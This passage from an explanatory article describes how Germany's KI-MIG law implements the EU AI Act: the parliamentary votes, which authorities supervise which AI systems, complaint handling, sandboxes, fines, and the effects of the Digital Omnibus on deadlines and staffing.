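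The committee also gave the Bundesnetzagentur a non-public register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, which the AI Act requires. Providers must enter their systems before putting them on the market, and federal bodies must register before using them. Länder bodies are exempt. This register differs from the public register of AI in government that AlgorithmWatch and the Greens had demanded.

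Some smaller changes affect companies and citizens more directly. The Bundesnetzagentur must publish the contact details of all responsible authorities on its website, and its complaints system must be easy to find and use. It also supervises AI used by insurance brokers, investment advisers and certain other intermediaries. The cabinet's wording had left unclear who would supervise this AI.

The Bundestag adopted a resolution along with the law (Bundesrat, *Beschluss des Deutschen Bundestages*, 2026). In the resolution, it supported the goal of a "one-stop shop" within the limits of the federal system and asked the Bundesnetzagentur to develop ways to measure how useful its advice is. The digital committee will also consult representatives of government, business, civil society and research every six months. The Greens had proposed a permanent advisory board with its own office and budget.

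### The votes in the Bundestag

The parties voted as follows in the digital committee and in the full Bundestag.

| Parliamentary group | Committee, 10 June | Bundestag, 11 June | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | For | For | The law uses existing structures and supports innovation |
| SPD | For | For | The amendments bring an early review and regular consultation |
| AfD | Against | Against | The law costs too much and involves too many authorities |
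| Greens | Against | Against | Supervision is too weak, under-resourced and not truly independent |
| The Left | Abstained | Against | The same people lead the chamber and the agency |

The Left did not vote the same way on the bill each time. According to the Bundestag's committee report, it abstained in the digital committee, where it welcomed the "overdue" supervisory structures but doubted the chamber's independence. On the same day it voted against the bill in the labour committee. In the final vote, heise online reported, the Left opposed the law along with the AfD and the Greens.

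The Greens also put forward 21 demands, including more staff for the Bundesnetzagentur, deadlines for dealing with complaints, a ban on biometric identification in public spaces, and binding guidelines from the data protection authorities on how to judge privacy questions. The AfD had rejected the bill itself, but it joined the coalition in voting these demands down in the digital committee.

### The Bundesrat's decision

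The Bundesrat's digital committee was still dissatisfied and, in the *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026) of 26 June, recommended calling the mediation committee for a "fundamental" revision of the law. It repeated the warnings about fragmentation, duplicated work and scarce specialists, and rejected the role of the Länder in supervising both products and public bodies. It suggested that, instead of a treaty, the law itself could extend the federation's powers under Article 87(3) of the constitution, which allows new federal authorities in areas where the federation can legislate. It did not repeat the Bundesrat's concern from March about the chamber's lack of independence.

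On 10 July the full Bundesrat did not follow the recommendation. Lower Saxony abstained, according to the voting record it published (Niedersachsen, 2026). An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because the Bundesrat needs a majority of all its votes to decide.

The Bundesrat (2026) decided not to request mediation. This ended its part in the process without formal consent, which the law did not need.

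## The law as enacted and its first months

Federal President Frank-Walter Steinmeier signed the KI-MIG on 22 July 2026, twelve days after the Bundesrat let it through. The law appeared in the Bundesgesetzblatt on 28 July (2026 I No. 223) and took effect on 29 July. That day the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that it was taking on "a key role, effective immediately".

### Which authority supervises which system

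Section 2(1) makes the Bundesnetzagentur the market surveillance authority for the AI Act unless the KI-MIG provides otherwise. The next seven paragraphs set out exceptions that depend on the product an AI system belongs to, its purpose or who uses it, so the same software can have different supervisors in different settings.

| AI system | Supervisor | Paragraph of section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring software at a private company | Bundesnetzagentur | 1 |
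| Credit scoring at a bank | BaFin | 3 |
| The same scoring tool at an insurance broker | Bundesnetzagentur | 1 and 4 |
| AI in a medical device | The authority that already inspects the device, usually a Land authority | 2 |
| Face recognition used by the Federal Police | AI market surveillance chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur | 5 |
| Face recognition used by a Land police force | An authority chosen under Land law | 6 |
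| A newspaper's AI tool for editing articles | An authority chosen under Land law | 8 |
| A federal tax authority's tool for selecting cases to audit | Bundesnetzagentur, but it needs the finance ministry's agreement to enforce | 1 and 7 |

The Bundesnetzagentur generally supervises hiring software used by private companies. If a state university uses the same program, the supervisor is an authority under Land law. If the program's developer also trained the general-purpose model behind it, the EU's AI Office supervises the product.

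In finance, BaFin is responsible even for banks that the European Central Bank supervises. Its remit depends on whether one of the listed institutions markets or uses the AI system. A software firm's scoring tool could therefore fall under the Bundesnetzagentur at first and under BaFin once a bank starts using it. For financial institutions that BaFin does not supervise, paragraph 4 assigns oversight of their AI to their own financial supervisor. That paragraph excludes insurance brokers and similar intermediaries. Many of these get their licences from chambers of industry and commerce, which are unlikely to have machine learning specialists.

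Because policing is split between the federal government and the Länder, two supervisors can be responsible for the same technology. At a large railway station, the Federal Police patrol the platforms and the Land police patrol the streets outside. If both forces bought the same face-recognition program, the chamber in Bonn and a Land authority would each assess it.

The media exception covers only AI used for journalism or advertising, so the Bundesnetzagentur still supervises a newspaper's hiring software. The agency's announcement names the media authorities of the Länder as the supervisors for the excepted uses, but the KI-MIG leaves that choice to Land law. Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, keeps its own system of supervision.

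The tax exception applies only when a federal authority uses AI to administer taxes and duties. It does not cover the local tax offices that most people deal with, because those belong to the Länder. Where the exception does apply, a finance ministry that disagrees with the agency can take over the case just by waiting for the deadline to pass.

### Complaints, advice and testing

The Bundesnetzagentur accepts complaints about any AI system, as proposed in KIMÜG, and under section 8 it must tell complainants which authority has their case. Other supervisors must pass on complaints that fall outside their remit and send the agency a copy of those they keep. The Bundesnetzagentur should therefore see every complaint that reaches a German AI supervisor, including those about banks and Länder police forces. This could help it spot a faulty product that several authorities have each encountered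 once. The law sets no deadline for dealing with complaints, although the Greens had asked for one. It extends the whistleblower protection act to reports of AI Act breaches.

As the single point of contact, the agency handles most of the other authorities' reports to the EU and provides the electronic forms for them. Under Section 6, the digital ministry instead writes the report on whether the German authorities have enough money and staff. The ministry also funds the agency's AI work, so it has to report on whether funding it provides is adequate.

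The coordination and competence centre, which Simmons & Simmons abbreviate as KoKIVO, must also regularly involve trade unions, businesses, researchers and civil society (section 5).

Section 12 lets public bodies ask the Bundesnetzagentur whether a particular program counts as AI and whether it is high-risk. The responsible federal or Land ministry must first sign an agreement with the agency and cover the cost, including staff costs. That makes the service less useful to a small public body with one question. The agency must publish the main reasons for its advice, so others can learn from it. Under this section, companies have a right only to general guidance, not to advice on an individual system.

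They can apply to a regulatory sandbox instead. The Bundesnetzagentur must run at least one, and other authorities may open their own. Small companies and start-ups have priority under the AI Act, and section 13 extends that priority to universities, their spin-offs and research institutions if the sandbox would help bring their applied research to market. If a project reuses personal data under the AI Act's special sandbox rules, the data protection authority assesses that part.

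The law keeps KIMÜG's rule that a test in real conditions outside a sandbox counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. The enacted version also covers products under Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and toys. An understaffed authority could approve such a test by default because it had not read the company's plan in time.

The agency keeps a non-public register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure (section 20). Other supervisors can see entries for systems in their own field, as far as they need them for their work.

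### Powers and fines

Section 11 gives every German market surveillance authority the inspection powers of EU product safety law and adapts them to software. Authorities can inspect or test a system through a programming interface or other remote access, and they can bring in outside specialists for the technical work. Officials may enter business premises only during normal hours, unless there is an urgent danger to public safety. Tax offices must disclose data covered by tax secrecy if the authority explains why it needs them. Classified information is better protected, but an authority can process it in individual cases when its work requires it. If a provider closes down, section 18 makes the liquidator responsible for keeping the system's documentation.

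Under German administrative law, a company's challenge to an order normally suspends the order until the challenge is decided, unless the authority has specifically required immediate compliance. Section 11(7) removes this suspension for BaFin's orders, so a bank told to switch off a scoring model must do so at once, even if it objects. The section also removes the suspension for certain orders about medical devices and radio equipment, but not for the Bundesnetzagentur's orders about hiring software, which an employer can usually delay by objecting.

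The law provides for two levels of fines. Section 15 creates offences with a maximum of €50,000, which fill gaps in the AI Act's own list. They include:

- withholding documents about a high-risk system from an authority, or refusing access to its logs;
- failing to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights where the AI Act requires it;
- failing to explain a decision to the person affected when a high-risk system contributed to it, for example in hiring or education;
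- failing, as a testing body, to give the required information to the notifying authority or other testing bodies.

For most other breaches, including the use of banned practices, the AI Act's far higher fines apply. The German and EU rules overlap in places. For example, an incomplete answer to an authority can fall under both section 15 and Article 99(5) of the AI Act, which sets a maximum fine of €7.5 million, 150 times the maximum under section 15. The EU rule would presumably take precedence.

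Section 16 makes the larger fines easier to impose on companies by excluding the usual German rule that an authority can fine a company only if someone in a leading position committed an offence. If a company contests a fine and the case reaches the public prosecutor, the prosecutor can drop the case only with the consent of the authority that imposed the fine.

These fines do not apply to public bodies. An authority can still order a ministry or police force to stop using a system, but under section 9 it must normally first notify the body that supervises the ministry or force and let that body comment. It can skip this step in an emergency, unless it is dealing with a law enforcement authority. The chamber would therefore have to notify the interior ministry and let it comment before acting against the Federal Police, however urgent the case. The ministry cannot tell the chamber what to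 decide.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 (Annex III) and August 2028 (Annex I), which postponed much of the work for which Germany had just created these authorities. The Bundesnetzagentur could enforce the bans from its first day as market surveillance authority. Further transparency rules for certain AI systems and AI-generated content took effect on 2 August, according to Bitkom's *Ab Sonntag greifen weitere Regeln des AI Acts* (2026). The new ban on intimate images followed on 2 December.

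A company that sells hiring software therefore has a supervisor but does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. The agency can already act if an employer uses AI to monitor its staff's emotions, but it cannot yet penalise the software company for failing to meet the AI Act's standards for training data.

Some official information and news reports still gave outdated dates. Schäfer's *Bundesnetzagentur*, a report of 29 July on the German technology site ComputerBase, gave August 2027 for the remaining high-risk duties. The Bundesnetzagentur's introductory page on AI linked to the announcement of its new role but still said the AI Act would apply in full from August 2027. It also still described the agency as "set to play a key role". A company relying on that page would prepare for Annex III four months too early. That mistake is fairly harmless, but the agency's main task at this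 stage is to give accurate information.

The Omnibus also moved part of the agency's remit to the AI Office. Section 2(1) of the KI-MIG does not include this change, but EU law takes precedence. The Bundesnetzagentur will therefore deal mainly with companies that build products on other companies' models, and with the businesses that use those products.

The Omnibus moved machinery out of Section A of Annex I, which would otherwise have cut machinery inspectors off from the competence centre's help. The drafters had prepared for this change by naming the EU's Machinery Regulation separately in Section 5.

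#### References to the 2024 version

Section 15 of the KI-MIG is less flexible than most of the law. It punishes breaches of the AI Act "in der Fassung vom 13. Juni 2024", meaning the original version. Elsewhere, the law mostly cites the AI Act without specifying a version, and its amendment to the social code expressly refers to the version in force at the time.

Fixing the version in section 15 makes sense because Germany's constitution requires the law to make clear in advance what it punishes, and a reference that changes whenever the EU amends its rules could fail that test. But if the EU rewrites one of the duties in section 15, conduct that breaches only the new wording carries no €50,000 fine until the Bundestag updates the reference.

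The original version also contains the old timetable. Read literally, section 15 might allow a fine for failing to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment in autumn 2026, although EU law does not require one until December 2027. A court would probably reject that reading because the duty would not yet have applied.

The larger fines have a firmer legal basis. The bans and the maximum amounts are in the AI Act, which applies directly in its current version, while sections 16 and 17 mainly add German procedure. The Bundesnetzagentur can therefore probably impose fines under the new ban on intimate images. The endnote in the Bundesgesetzblatt lists no amendment to the AI Act, but a company that relied on this would have a weak defence against a directly applicable EU ban. The gap affects only the smaller offences, and most of these concern high-risk systems, so the Bundestag has until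 December 2027 to close it before it matters much.

### August to December 2026

On 26 August, Moraht (2026) reported in *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* that the federal government planned no additional posts for the agency's work on services and platforms. The agency had taken on the AI Act and the Data Act that year and was about to add the rules on political advertising. Moraht called the gap between the planned posts and the calculated need enormous.

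The 43 posts in the cabinet's bill were an estimate of what the AI work would require, and only the federal budget can create them. Moraht's report covers all the agency's digital work, so it does not show how many of the 43 are missing. The later start of the high-risk duties makes the shortage less urgent, but specialists take time to recruit and train. BaFin is in a better position because the KI-MIG lets it pass the cost of AI supervision on to the financial industry, while the Bundesnetzagentur has to compete for money in the federal budget.

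The AI regulatory sandbox was not ready when the law took effect. The AI Act originally required each member state to have one by 2 August 2026, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Fostering innovation*. Four days before that date, the agency still described setting one up as a future task. It had already completed a trial run, and in March it announced in *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026) that the results would inform the design of the real sandbox. It also planned to share the results with the Länder so that they could set up their own sandboxes.

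The Bundesnetzagentur's AI service desk was already running. It offers companies an online tool that gives a first estimate of a system's risk level, information on EU guidelines and codes of practice, and help with training staff. The agency's website also has a page on banned practices, *Verbotene Praktiken*. This guidance is not binding, and the agency points out that only the courts can settle what the AI Act means.

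For many companies, the data protection authorities may matter more for now. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, an article on a data protection consultancy's blog, argues that they usually do when companies use AI. The consultancy has an interest in that conclusion, but the law partly supports it. EU data protection law already applies to a hiring tool that processes applicants' data, whereas the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet. Section 9 of the KI-MIG also requires AI supervisors to involve the data protection authorities whenever a case touches their remit. The argument is weaker for banned practices and AI-generated content, where a data protection authority can act only if personal data are involved and cannot impose the AI Act's fines on a private company.

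The Federal Office for Information Security may soon hand over its temporary role in authorising testing bodies for biometric systems to the authority under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The Bundestag had passed the law implementing that act by mid-October (Neumann and Koch, 2026, *Newsletter #5 (September/Oktober 2026)*).

The Länder had more to arrange, since each needs supervisors for its own public bodies and for AI in the media. After the Bundestag vote in June, Bitkom called consistent application across all 16 Länder the real test of the law. The KI-MIG sets no deadline for the Länder to choose supervisors, and the Bundesnetzagentur does not take over where a Land has yet to choose, because section 2(6) refers these cases to Land law without exception. If a Land's general rules on administrative responsibility do not fill the gap, its schools and police could use AI with no market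 surveillance authority to supervise them, as was the case throughout Germany until July.

The Bundesnetzagentur's announcement of 29 July states that the Länder may delegate the supervision of AI systems to it. But the enacted law contains no clause providing for this, and the coalition had not taken up the Bundesrat's proposal for one. Delegation might still be possible by agreement, since several Länder have used such agreements to have the agency regulate smaller energy networks. A Land that wants to do the same for AI would have to negotiate the terms, including who pays, without guidance from the KI-MIG.
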